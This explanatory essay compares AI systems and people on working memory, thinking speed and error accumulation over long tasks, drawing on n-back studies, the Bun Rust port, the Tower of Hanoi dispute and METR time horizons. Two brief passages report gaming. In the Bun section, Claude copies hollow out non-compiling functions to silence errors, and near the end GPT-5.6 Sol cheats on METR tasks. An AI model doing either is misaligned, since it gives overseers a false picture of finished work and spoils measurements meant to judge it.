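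In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) checked whether 15 open models, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, were using the wrong n in the n-back task, which asks whether each letter matches the one n places earlier. A different n fitted the answers best in only 14 of 90 cases, but the models still got worse as n grew. Their median sensitivity, which is 0 for guessing, fell from 2.57 at n = 1 to 0.91 at n = 4. They did especially badly on lures, letters that repeat at nearly the right distance. In the 2-back task, they wrongly reported a match for a median of 79% of lures one place off, compared with 4% of other non-matching letters.

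People fall for lures too, but a person may have forgotten the right letter, while the model still has it in its context. Gong tested two explanations for the model's errors. The model might attend to the wrong letter, or it might attend to the right one while information about other letters also affects its decision.

When models missed a true match, the important parts of the attention mechanism were focused elsewhere in at most 16% of cases. On lures, attention usually went to the lure, as expected of a mechanism that matches identical letters. But the model also had the information to reject the lure. A simple classifier reading the model's internal numbers could tell matches from lures almost perfectly, while the model's own answers barely separated them.

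Gong then intervened to make the models' attention more selective, which raised median sensitivity by at most 0.05. Partly erasing the identity of the other letters raised it by 0.60 and helped in 42 of 43 cases. This isn't a practical fix, because the experimenter must already know which letter matters. But the result suggests that these models fail at separating relevant from irrelevant information, much as Unsworth and Engle proposed for people.

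This is fairly strong evidence about small models on short lists. Each test sequence had only 24 letters, so the experiments don't rule out that attention becomes spread too thinly over 100,000 tokens. It is also unclear whether the same explanation holds for the largest models, although erasing the competing letters helped more in the bigger models that Gong tested.

### Combining items

Klein's limit applies to combining facts, which is probably what matters most for deliberate reasoning. A forecaster may remember twenty facts about Poland and still be unable to work out how they affect one another.

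Results are less clear on tests that require combining facts. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) extended NoLiMa to texts of a million characters, added a version with two needles, and required models to cite their evidence. It attributes the difficulty mainly to finding the evidence. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that models do worse in longer contexts even when they retrieve everything they need. Both could be right, since a model may miss a fact in one task and misuse it in another.

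Neither is a direct test of Klein's limit. To test it directly, researchers could describe an invented economy with known rules, ask an AI system for its state after several steps, and add factors until the answers went wrong. Three factors and six transitions would be roughly the human level. They should run the test both with and without a chain of thought, because writing down each state turns one large simulation into many small ones. People should likewise be tested with and without paper. Researchers would also have to count mistakes that build up over many steps separately, or they would mistake them for a failure of memory.

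### Memory management outside the model

The software around a model controls what goes into the context window, so it can change how much the model remembers. For example, the software might replace old text with a summary or pass on only the passages relevant to the question. Like Wang and Sun's fake exchange, this could help by making outdated text compete less with current text.

*UNREAL* gives some evidence that choosing passages helps. On LOFT, a set of long-context tasks, reading selected passages gave better results than reading the full context, at every selection size tested.

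Leaving text out also has a drawback. Wang and Sun point out that their fake exchange weakens the influence of everything before it, but real tasks often require some of that earlier information. A summary causes the same problem if it omits a detail that matters later.

### Several streams of attention

Sotala suggests that an AI could also get around a small working memory by having several at once. A person who pauses a forecast to research one detail has to remember the larger question and judge whether the detail is still worth the time. An AI could give each detail to a separate stream of attention while keeping a main stream on the overall question.

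Sotala develops this idea using LIDA, a computer model of the mind. In LIDA, small programs compete to bring different pieces of information to attention, and the winner determines what the system does next. If the system were predicting whether Saudi Arabia will agree to cut oil production, one group of programs might try to bring the country's finances to attention, and another might do the same for oil prices. Sotala would let both groups succeed if both topics seemed relevant enough. Each topic would get its own workspace, the results from both would go into a shared long-term memory, and a supervising stream would divide resources between them.

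Evidence from human teams gives some support to this idea. In a forecasting tournament that Sotala cites, teams beat individuals with similar training by 0.05 to 0.10 points after one year, and by 0.02 to 0.08 after two, on a standard measure of error where random guessing scores 0.5. Sotala expects streams within one AI to gain more, because team members each had to read much of the same material and could share what they learned only as fast as they could write and read.

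Language models can already approximate such streams, since several copies can work at once, each with its own context window. In Wang and Sun's fixed-length experiment, Llama 4 Maverick failed to track 46 categories but was nearly perfect with two, which suggests that 23 copies tracking two categories each would get most of them right.

Separate streams would help less when the parts of a problem affect one another. Klein's professor thought that rising unemployment might force the Polish government to abandon its reforms, and that the reforms would determine how far unemployment rose. Predicting unemployment in one stream would still require predicting what the government would do.

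## Comparing speed

"Speed" can refer to at least four quantities, and an AI system can be far ahead of people on one and barely ahead on another. The switching rate is how often a basic component, such as a neuron or a transistor, can change state. The delay per thought is the time between a question and its answer. Output per second is how much a person or system produces, and it can rise without shorter delays if several thoughts happen at once. For example, running 23 copies of a model gets more work done, but no single copy thinks any faster. The time to finish a task also includes everything that has to happen between thoughts, such as waiting for a colleague's approval.

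A machine whose components are faster by some factor does not necessarily finish tasks faster by the same factor, though people often assume it does.

### Components and signals

In a passage that AI Impacts reproduces, Bostrom puts the peak firing rate of a neuron at about 200 Hz. A modern microprocessor runs at about 2 GHz, ten million times faster. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second at most, while processors can communicate optically at the speed of light, 300 million metres a second, which is 2.5 million times faster.

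Signal speed limits how big a mind can be if its parts have to stay in close contact. Bostrom's example requires a signal to travel between any two parts and back within 10 milliseconds. A nerve signal covers 0.6 metres in the 5 milliseconds available each way, so the largest brain that meets the requirement is a sphere 0.6 metres across, with a volume of (4/3)π × 0.3³ ≈ 0.11 cubic metres, or about 80 human brains. At the speed of light, the sphere could be 1,500 kilometres across, with a volume of about 1.8 × 10^18 cubic metres. Bostrom's figure is about a third of that, 6.1 × 10^17 cubic metres, which is still the volume of a dwarf planet and would fit signals travelling at 70% of the speed of light, roughly their speed in optical fibre.

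The low switching rate also limits how many steps a brain can do one after another. Neurons fire at most 200 times a second, so if each step has to wait for a neuron to fire, a task that takes under a second can't involve much more than a hundred steps in a row. Bostrom thinks the number may be only a few dozen. The brain can recognise a face in under a second because billions of neurons work at the same time. Working in parallel doesn't help when each step needs the result of the one before, and Bostrom points out that many important algorithms are like this.

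This is a good argument that a machine could do long chains of steps much faster than a brain. Whether a particular AI system does so depends on how it uses its hardware.

### How fast people think

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour conveys information at about 10 bits a second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An advanced typist, for example, copies 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist handles about 10 bits a second. Typists rely on this predictability, since they slow down sharply when typing random characters.

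Human speed seems to be limited by more than slow fingers. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2^65 possible positions, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits a second. Competitors tend to spend about as long studying the cube as turning it. If the hands were the bottleneck, we would expect turning to take much longer. Memory contests give similar figures, from about 5 bits a second for binary digits to 18 for a shuffled pack of cards.

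Ten bits a second is only a rough figure. Zheng and Meister's own table gives 28 to 45 bits a second for reading English and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. They are interested in a much larger gap, between these rates and the roughly 1.6 billion bits a second that the light-sensitive cone cells in a single eye can transmit.

The estimate also leaves a lot out. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that it counts only differences that change the outcome of the task, so hitting a key harder doesn't increase it. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates.

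For deliberate reasoning, the bigger problem is that bits of output don't measure the work behind them. A chess player who spends ten minutes choosing among 30 legal moves produces about 5 bits, or less than 0.01 bits a second, even though the player may be thinking hard the whole time. The figure of 10 bits a second is best read as a limit on how fast people take in and act on information, and we can infer little from it about how long a hard thought takes.

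The speed of a mind's components is a poor predictor of the speed of the whole mind. A typical neuron in the cortex fires only a few times a second and transmits about 10 bits a second, which is about the same rate as an entire person. Zheng and Meister have no settled explanation for this. Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, and he called their inability to do so "a deep mystery". AI systems don't have this restriction, since engineers can run as many copies of a model as their hardware allows.

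### How fast language models read and write

A language model reads much faster than it writes. Suppose a model with 70 billion one-byte weights, or 70 GB in total, runs on a chip that can read 3.35 TB a second from its memory, as Nvidia's H100 can. The weights don't fit next to the arithmetic circuits, so the chip has to fetch all 70 GB to produce one token, which takes 70/3,350 = 0.021 seconds. Each token depends on the one before it, so the chip has to fetch the weights again every time and can write at most about 48 tokens a second.

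The arithmetic takes very little of this time. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition per token, which comes to 140 billion operations. A chip that does 10^15 operations a second spends 0.14 milliseconds on them and another 20 milliseconds waiting for weights to arrive.

Reading is different because the model has the whole text from the start. The chip can apply each batch of weights to thousands of tokens before fetching the next, so arithmetic limits the speed. At 140 billion operations per token, the chip processes about 7,100 tokens a second. A document of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 14 seconds, and the attention comparisons take about as long again. The same document has around 75,000 words, which would take a person between two and four hours at Zheng and Meister's reading rates and 5 bits a word. The model reads 300 to 500 times faster, although it may not use all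 of the text well.

The speed advantage is much smaller in writing than in switching rate, where it is ten million. At 48 tokens a second, the model writes about 36 words a second, 18 times as fast as the advanced typist. That is about 180 bits a second by Zheng and Meister's method of counting. Each token takes a 2 GHz chip more than 40 million clock cycles.

The chip's speed at sequential steps also goes largely unused. A model with 80 layers, each with several operations that must run in order, does a few hundred large sequential steps per token. This isn't much more than Bostrom's hundred steps for a second of brain activity. To reason through more steps than that, the model has to write more tokens, at 48 a second. A 10,000-token chain of thought takes about three and a half minutes, so a reasoning model can easily be slower than a person on a question the person finds simple.

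Engineers have several ways to raise the limit of 48. They can divide the weights among eight chips so that each fetches only an eighth as much, though the chips lose some time exchanging results. They can design models that use only some of their weights for each token. They can also have a small model guess the next few tokens and the large model check all the guesses in one pass.

Serving many users at once raises total output without reducing each user's wait. The chip can fetch the weights once and use them to write the next token in 64 conversations. Total output could then approach 3,000 tokens a second, but each user would still get at most 48. Customers can therefore learn very little from an advertised total about how long they will wait.

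### When one part of a task gets faster

Most tasks include some work that a faster mind can't speed up, such as running an experiment or waiting for a signature. Amdahl's law gives a way to calculate how much this work limits the overall speedup. Sotala cites the law in discussing how much extra processors would help a digital mind.

Suppose a task takes 1 unit of time, and a machine can do a fraction f of it n times faster. That part now takes f/n, while the rest still takes 1 − f. The new total is (1 − f) + f/n, so the task as a whole gets faster by a factor of

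1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If 90% of a task runs 1,000 times faster, the whole task runs 1/(0.1 + 0.0009), or 9.9, times faster. Making that 90% infinitely fast would raise the overall gain only to 10 times. Halving the share that isn't sped up, from 10% to 5%, would raise it to 19.6 times, even with the rest still running only 1,000 times faster.

Amdahl wrote about programs running on many processors, but the same arithmetic applies to thinking faster. A faster mind and a larger team speed up different fractions of a task. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person who ran at ten times the normal speed would find it ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one. The larger team speeds up only a small fraction of this task because the search doesn't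 divide into parts.

Sotala also reports a reply by Gustafson (1988), who observed that people with more processors tend to take on bigger problems. Suppose a study takes ten hours, one for data collection and nine for analysis. If the analysis becomes 1,000 times faster, the study takes just over an hour, which is 9.9 times faster than before. But the researchers could instead keep working for ten hours and do analysis that would previously have taken 9,000 hours. They would then finish this larger study about 900 times faster than they could have before. Both calculations are right, but the second is relevant only if somebody wants the larger analysis.

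According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom expects that the outside world would seem very slow to a much faster mind, and that it might partly cope by being tiny or virtual. In a simulated laboratory, for instance, it wouldn't have to wait for real chemicals to react, though this only helps if the simulation is accurate.

### Two cases from software

Programming is a good place to look for faster completion of whole tasks, because computers can do much of the writing and testing. (Time horizons, a common measure of progress in this area, describe how long a task a model can complete and not how quickly it does so.)

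*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program for running and packaging JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust, which rules out many kinds of memory error. In 11 days, copies of Anthropic's model Claude translated 535,496 lines of code and got the new version to pass all of Bun's tests. About 64 copies were working at the busiest times. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, which makes the port about 33 times faster in calendar time.

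The figure of a year is only Sumner's estimate, since nobody did the port by hand. He also works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used a version of the model that the company had not yet released.

The task suited a language model unusually well. The old program defined exactly what the new one should do, and more than a million automatic checks that didn't depend on the programming language could find where the new one behaved differently. Few software projects start with either. Sumner still spent most of the 11 days watching for problems and changing the instructions. At one stage, for example, copies of Claude removed the contents of functions that wouldn't compile to make the errors go away.

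Writing the new code took only a small part of the port's total time. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that this took about two days, followed by about 12 hours of fixing code that wouldn't compile. Much of the rest went to finding and fixing test failures. If writing the code had taken no time, the port would still have taken nine days, making it only 1.2 times as fast.

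Judging by the token counts, the copies also seem to have spent a lot of time waiting. They wrote 690 million tokens, or about 730 a second over the 11 days. If 64 copies had run throughout, each would have averaged 11 tokens a second. There weren't always 64, but copies also had to wait for other programs. Sumner reports that one slow search could freeze the machine's disk for minutes. The copies also read 5.9 billion new tokens, nearly nine times as many as they wrote.

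How long the port took also depends on what counts as finishing. Sumner merged the new code into Bun's main version on day 11, but he didn't yet think it was ready to release. It broke 19 things that used to work, all of which the team has since fixed. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, began using the port about six weeks after the work started. Willison (2026) found evidence of this in his own copy of the tool in mid-July, 11 weeks after the start, when Bun's latest regular release was still the one written in Zig.

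The second case is a whole software company, which He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. Its chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before anyone merges them. The average active developer made 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

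Some of that increase may have had other causes. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, which removes changes that affected everybody. This gave their preferred estimate, a gain of 1.46 times at the level of AI use in April 2026. However, developers chose when to start using AI, and other statistical methods gave smaller and less certain effects. The firm also put no limit on spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an average.

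The number of pull requests is an imperfect measure of useful work, especially once it becomes a target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers weren't raising the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces. He et al. found no sudden drop in quality, though their measures could miss defects that take longer to appear.

Even so, the result concerns output per second, not the time to finish a change. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took 22% longer from first commit to merging or closing than others by the same developer in the same month, after allowing for size. They may have been harder in ways the data don't capture. A shortage of reviewers probably also contributed, because the company's total pull requests rose 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times.

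The company dealt with this partly by having people review a smaller share of pull requests. That share fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The gain might have been smaller without that change. Monthly spending on Claude Code per developer rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, but pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold.

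It is less clear whether AI-written code needs more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no difference in rounds, but about 9% more human comments. Both results suggest that AI-written code takes more of a reviewer's attention, but neither effect is large.

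He et al. also list earlier experiments, in which AI made developers 21% to 56% faster on isolated tasks but made experienced open-source developers 19% slower. Those tools were older and weaker, but the range of results still fits Amdahl's law, because an isolated exercise is mostly writing code, while work on a large existing project involves much more checking and understanding.

### The speed explosion

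The best-known argument about machine speed assumes that faster components complete tasks faster. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, traces this "speed explosion" argument to Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and quotes a short version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of work by human-level designers, and AI systems take over the design. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that six months. These times (2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) add up to four years, so speed would become infinite within four years.

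Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics rule this out, but he thinks human thought is probably nowhere near the physical limits. Machines could therefore still become far faster than people in a short time. He also separates this argument from the intelligence explosion, because a mind could become faster without becoming more intelligent in any other way. Yudkowsky has since marked his article as obsolete.

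The argument has a problem long before any physical limit, because it assumes that the designers think twice as fast whenever computing speed doubles. Whether they do depends on which part of the computer improves. Doubling the arithmetic speed of the chip in the earlier example would leave the model writing 48 tokens a second, because the chip would still have to wait for data from memory. Sotala made the related point in 2012 that gains in computing power were coming increasingly from doing more things in parallel.

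The new computers also have to be built, and Sotala names the time this takes as a possible bottleneck. If each generation takes six months to build, however fast its designers think, ten doublings take four years of design and five years of building. That is nine years in total, compared with 25 if the designers stayed at human speed. The machines would then be about 1,000 times faster, and each further doubling would take just over six months, so on these assumptions their speed would never become infinite.

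## Comparing error rates over long tasks

A system that takes many steps quickly also has many chances to make a mistake. Bostrom counts reliability among the advantages of machines. In a passage that AI Impacts reproduces, he says that transistors are more reliable than neurons, and that brains tire after a few hours of work while microprocessors don't. The only benefit he suggests from reliable parts is a modest one, that a machine could avoid using several noisy elements to store one bit.

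Reliable hardware doesn't guarantee reliable reasoning, as the carrying errors of language models showed. When a model writes that 7 times 8 is 54, the chip has almost certainly done every multiplication and addition correctly, but the weights made 54 too likely. The software can also introduce errors, because it usually picks the next token at random according to the probabilities the model assigns. If the model gives the right digit a probability of 99.5%, the software will pick a wrong one about once in 200 tries. Error rates therefore have to be compared per step of reasoning rather than per hardware operation.

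### How small error rates add up

Step accuracy is the probability of getting one step of a longer task right. Suppose that every step has the same accuracy p, that mistakes are independent, and that a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of getting n steps right is then p multiplied by itself n times, or p^n. To find the length at which the success rate falls to s, set p^n = s and take logarithms, which gives

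n = ln s / ln p

For a 50% success rate, this is ln 0.5 / ln p.

| Step accuracy | Chance of 100 correct steps | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 | 4 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

A model that makes a tenth as many mistakes per step can complete tasks about ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that progress can therefore look slower than it is. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% barely changes the score on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of task that a model completes half the time.

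Human slip rates depend heavily on the task. Safety engineers have used a method called HEART since the 1980s to estimate the chance of error, which it puts at about 0.04% for a thoroughly familiar task that an expert does carefully, with time to correct mistakes, and about 2% for a routine task done quickly. Ray Panko reviewed experiments and audits of spreadsheets and found mistakes in roughly 1% to 5% of formula cells. These are rough figures, and writing one formula may take several mental steps. Even at 1%, a spreadsheet with 200 formulas has only a 13% chance of having no mistakes.

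Neither people nor models fit the formula exactly. Their accuracy can change during a task, and they can catch some of their own mistakes.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy stays constant. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received one of the words, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt supplied the method and all the facts, so the task required no planning.

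All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have had about a 50% chance of completing 69 turns without one. Sinha and colleagues measured each turn separately and found that accuracy fell as the task went on.

One possible reason was the growing length of the text, which can make a model lose track of items. Another was that the model's earlier mistakes were causing new ones. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The largest models they tested, which have over 200 billion parameters, were still nearly perfect when the history contained no wrong answers, but their accuracy dropped as the share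 of wrong answers rose. Smaller models lost accuracy for both reasons.

The paper calls this effect self-conditioning. It makes sense for a system trained to predict the next token, because a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. The effect looks a little like tiredness, but what reduced it was removing the earlier turns from the context window, rather than rest. Telling models to check their answers didn't fully solve it.

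Earlier mistakes had little effect on the accuracy of reasoning models. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to aim for the right answer more than for a likely continuation. The software also deleted their reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped them treat each turn as a fresh problem. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

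Written reasoning also let models do far more steps in one turn. Even very large models couldn't reliably add more than six numbers without it. When reasoning in writing, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the formula above, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one mistake in 9,800 steps, and Gemini's to one in 540.

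GPT-5's error rate is about a quarter of the 0.04% that HEART gives for an expert doing a familiar task carefully. The comparison is rough because nobody gave people the same task, and a long sum doesn't have to be done in order. Still, a person with paper who added 2,176 numbers without a mistake would be doing very well. These results are for models from 2025.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks. A player moves the stack from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so ten disks take at least 1,023, and each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum.

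In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple (2025) used this and other puzzles to compare reasoning models with ordinary ones. Ordinary models did as well or better on small puzzles and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on large ones. The paper presents this collapse as a fundamental limitation that reasoning only postpones.

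However, a model that understands the puzzle perfectly could collapse in the same way. If it made one mistake per thousand moves, it would solve eight disks 77% of the time, ten disks 36% of the time and twelve disks only 2% of the time, because doubling the number of moves squares the chance of success. Sinha and colleagues interpret Apple's result this way. They note that the models followed the right plan for many moves before going wrong, which suggests that they found the plan but failed to carry it out.

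*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, makes different objections. Some of the puzzles had no solution, so a model could only fail them. Others required very long answers. At ten tokens a move, solving the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks would take over 300,000 tokens. The reply also argues that a long solution doesn't make a puzzle hard, since every move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule.

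The first two objections cover only puzzles that were impossible or whose solutions were too long to fit. The explanation that slips accumulate is more general, and it seems better for the Tower of Hanoi. The models still have a real weakness, because someone who needs a thousand correct moves can't rely on a model just because it understands the rule.

### Voting and checking

Repeating each step can make up for a mediocre step accuracy. Suppose a system produces three answers and takes the majority. If each is right 99% of the time and mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

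3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 0.03%. The length of task with a 50% success rate rises from 69 steps to about 2,300, for three times the computation.

Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied voting to a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. A system that answered once per move would need to average fewer than one mistake in 1.5 million moves to have an even chance of finishing without an error. Their system, MAKER, gave each move to a separate agent and collected answers until one led by enough votes.

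It is possible to work out how much this helps. Suppose a step has one right answer and one tempting wrong answer, and voting stops when either leads by k votes. The wrong answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k)

If each vote has a 99% chance of being correct and an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the chance that a wrong answer wins is about one in a million. If each vote has a 99.9% chance of being correct, it is about one in a billion. Meyerson and colleagues' system completed the whole puzzle without an error, and did so again with a simpler rule under which the first answer to get a set number of votes won.

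This is good evidence that error correction can help a language model complete a very long task. It is weaker evidence about difficult reasoning, because the rule for each move was known in advance, and a few lines of ordinary code solve the same puzzle perfectly. Voting also requires answers that the software can easily compare, and two good plans for a research project will rarely match.

The bigger weakness is that copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that in half of the cases where a model with 99% accuracy errs, every copy makes the same mistake. Three votes then leave an error rate of about 0.51%, and the 50% length rises only to 136 steps instead of 2,300. More copies would barely help, because they can't outvote a mistake they all share. Systematic biases, unlike slips, cause this problem.

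In the million-step task, a few moves needed many more rounds of voting than the rest, which suggests shared mistakes. MAKER limited their effect by discarding answers with warning signs, such as excessive length. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting made only a marginal difference on the running totals.

A system can instead find and fix its mistakes. If each step is 99% accurate and the system fixes 90% of its errors, its effective accuracy rises to 99.9% per step, which gives it about a 50% chance of completing 693 steps without an uncorrected error. The automatic tests in the Bun port were able to catch errors because they came from outside the model that wrote the code.

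Asking a model to check itself is riskier. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites evidence that prompting models to reconsider can make them change correct answers to wrong ones. If the check above also spoiled one right answer in 200, the error rate would be about 0.6% and the 50% length would be only 116 steps. A useful evaluation would count both the answers that checking corrects and those it spoils.

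### METR's time horizons

Because most real work can't be divided into equal, countable steps, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to do it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. They found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, mainly because models had become more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, reasoning logically and using tools.

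To estimate a horizon, METR runs a model several times on each of a large set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the time humans take to do the task. The 50% and 80% horizons are the human times at which the curve predicts a 50% and 80% chance of success.

The human times come mostly from professionals whom METR paid to attempt the tasks. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that these professionals had much less background knowledge than someone doing similar work in their own job. A task listed at two hours is therefore closer to two hours of work for a new hire than for an experienced colleague.

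The people who attempted these tasks often failed too. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) estimates from METR's graph of human performance that they succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks an hour and a half long. Several models have since outperformed them by the same standard. But these people differed in ability, and some may have given up on tasks they could have finished, so the graph probably understates what a good specialist can do.

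### Does the failure rate stay constant?

Ord proposed a simple explanation for METR's curves. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of human work that a task contains. Its success rate then halves every time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, much as a radioactive sample halves in a fixed time. If T is the 50% horizon, the success rate on a task of length t is

S(t) = 0.5^(t/T)

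This is p^n with minutes in place of steps. Researchers can test it, because it implies that the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 times the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon about a seventieth of the 50% horizon.

| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first estimate | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, revised estimate | 55 min | 18 min | 20 min |
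| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 93 min | 27 min |

The first row comes from Ord and the second from *The Ineliminable Anchor*. The figures for GPT-5 come from a forum comment by tdko. The model fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet well but Claude Opus 4.5 badly. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon on METR's original set of tasks was less than a third of the prediction.

Some of that gap could be noise. Aigazine reports METR's 50% horizon for Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from just under 2 hours to over 20 hours. Even a 2-hour horizon would predict 39 minutes, which is still longer than the 27-minute figure, though that figure is also uncertain.

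The time a task takes humans may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for models than 2-minute tasks. An 80% horizon within that range is hard to estimate precisely, because a small change in a model's success rate can change the horizon a lot.

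By February 2026, Ord had changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, which uses a formula with one more parameter, k:

S(t) = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

A k of 1 gives the constant failure rate, while a smaller k means the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for most AI models and 0.37 for people. With k = 0.6, the predicted 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 drops from 93 minutes to 44, which is closer to the measured 27 minutes but still too high.

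The lower figure for people may mean that they recover better from mistakes, so their success rate falls more slowly on long tasks. In the original paper, Ord had already noted this slower decline in METR's data. People still succeeded more than 20% of the time on tasks of around 12 hours, whereas a constant failure rate would predict about 6%.

Ord himself raised another explanation in 2025. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate within each of two kinds of task, but half of all tasks are hard, with a 50% horizon of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a horizon of 160 minutes. Its average success rate on 10-minute tasks is 73%, so a constant failure rate overall would give 28% on 40-minute tasks. The actual average would be 45%, because nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from the easy kind. The failure rate therefore seems to fall over time, even though it stays constant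 within every task. Mixing people of different abilities has the same effect.

In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that curves of the kind METR fits can't rule out a failure rate that rises during a task, so Zhao also compares repeated attempts at the same task. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task should be as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. In METR's newer data, succeeding twice at a task was typically about as likely as succeeding once at a task only 1.6 times as long. Doubling a task's length therefore lowered the chance of success more than requiring two successes at the original length, which suggests that the failure rate rises during a task.

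That conclusion depends on several assumptions, including that the attempts are independent. It also no longer holds for the leading models in the newer data when Zhao includes only tasks with measured human times. And a rising rate could mean that longer tasks are harder per minute. To settle this, researchers would need to test agents on shorter and longer versions of the same task. Until they do, neither the estimate of 0.6 for models nor the estimate of 0.37 for people is good evidence about how well each group recovers from mistakes.

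Repeated attempts also show that many failures aren't random. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian, cited by Zhao, found that every run had the same result in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Voting would not help with the tasks that GPT-5 always failed, and the time between its mistakes would do little to explain why it failed them.

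### The latest horizons

In January 2026, METR re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and mostly got results within the earlier margins of error (METR, 2026). But it has had trouble measuring recent models, because a horizon estimate requires tasks that are too hard for the model, and these have been running out. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this set of tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

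GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, sometimes cheated on the tasks, which made its horizon hard to measure. Metavert reports that the horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these a robust measurement.

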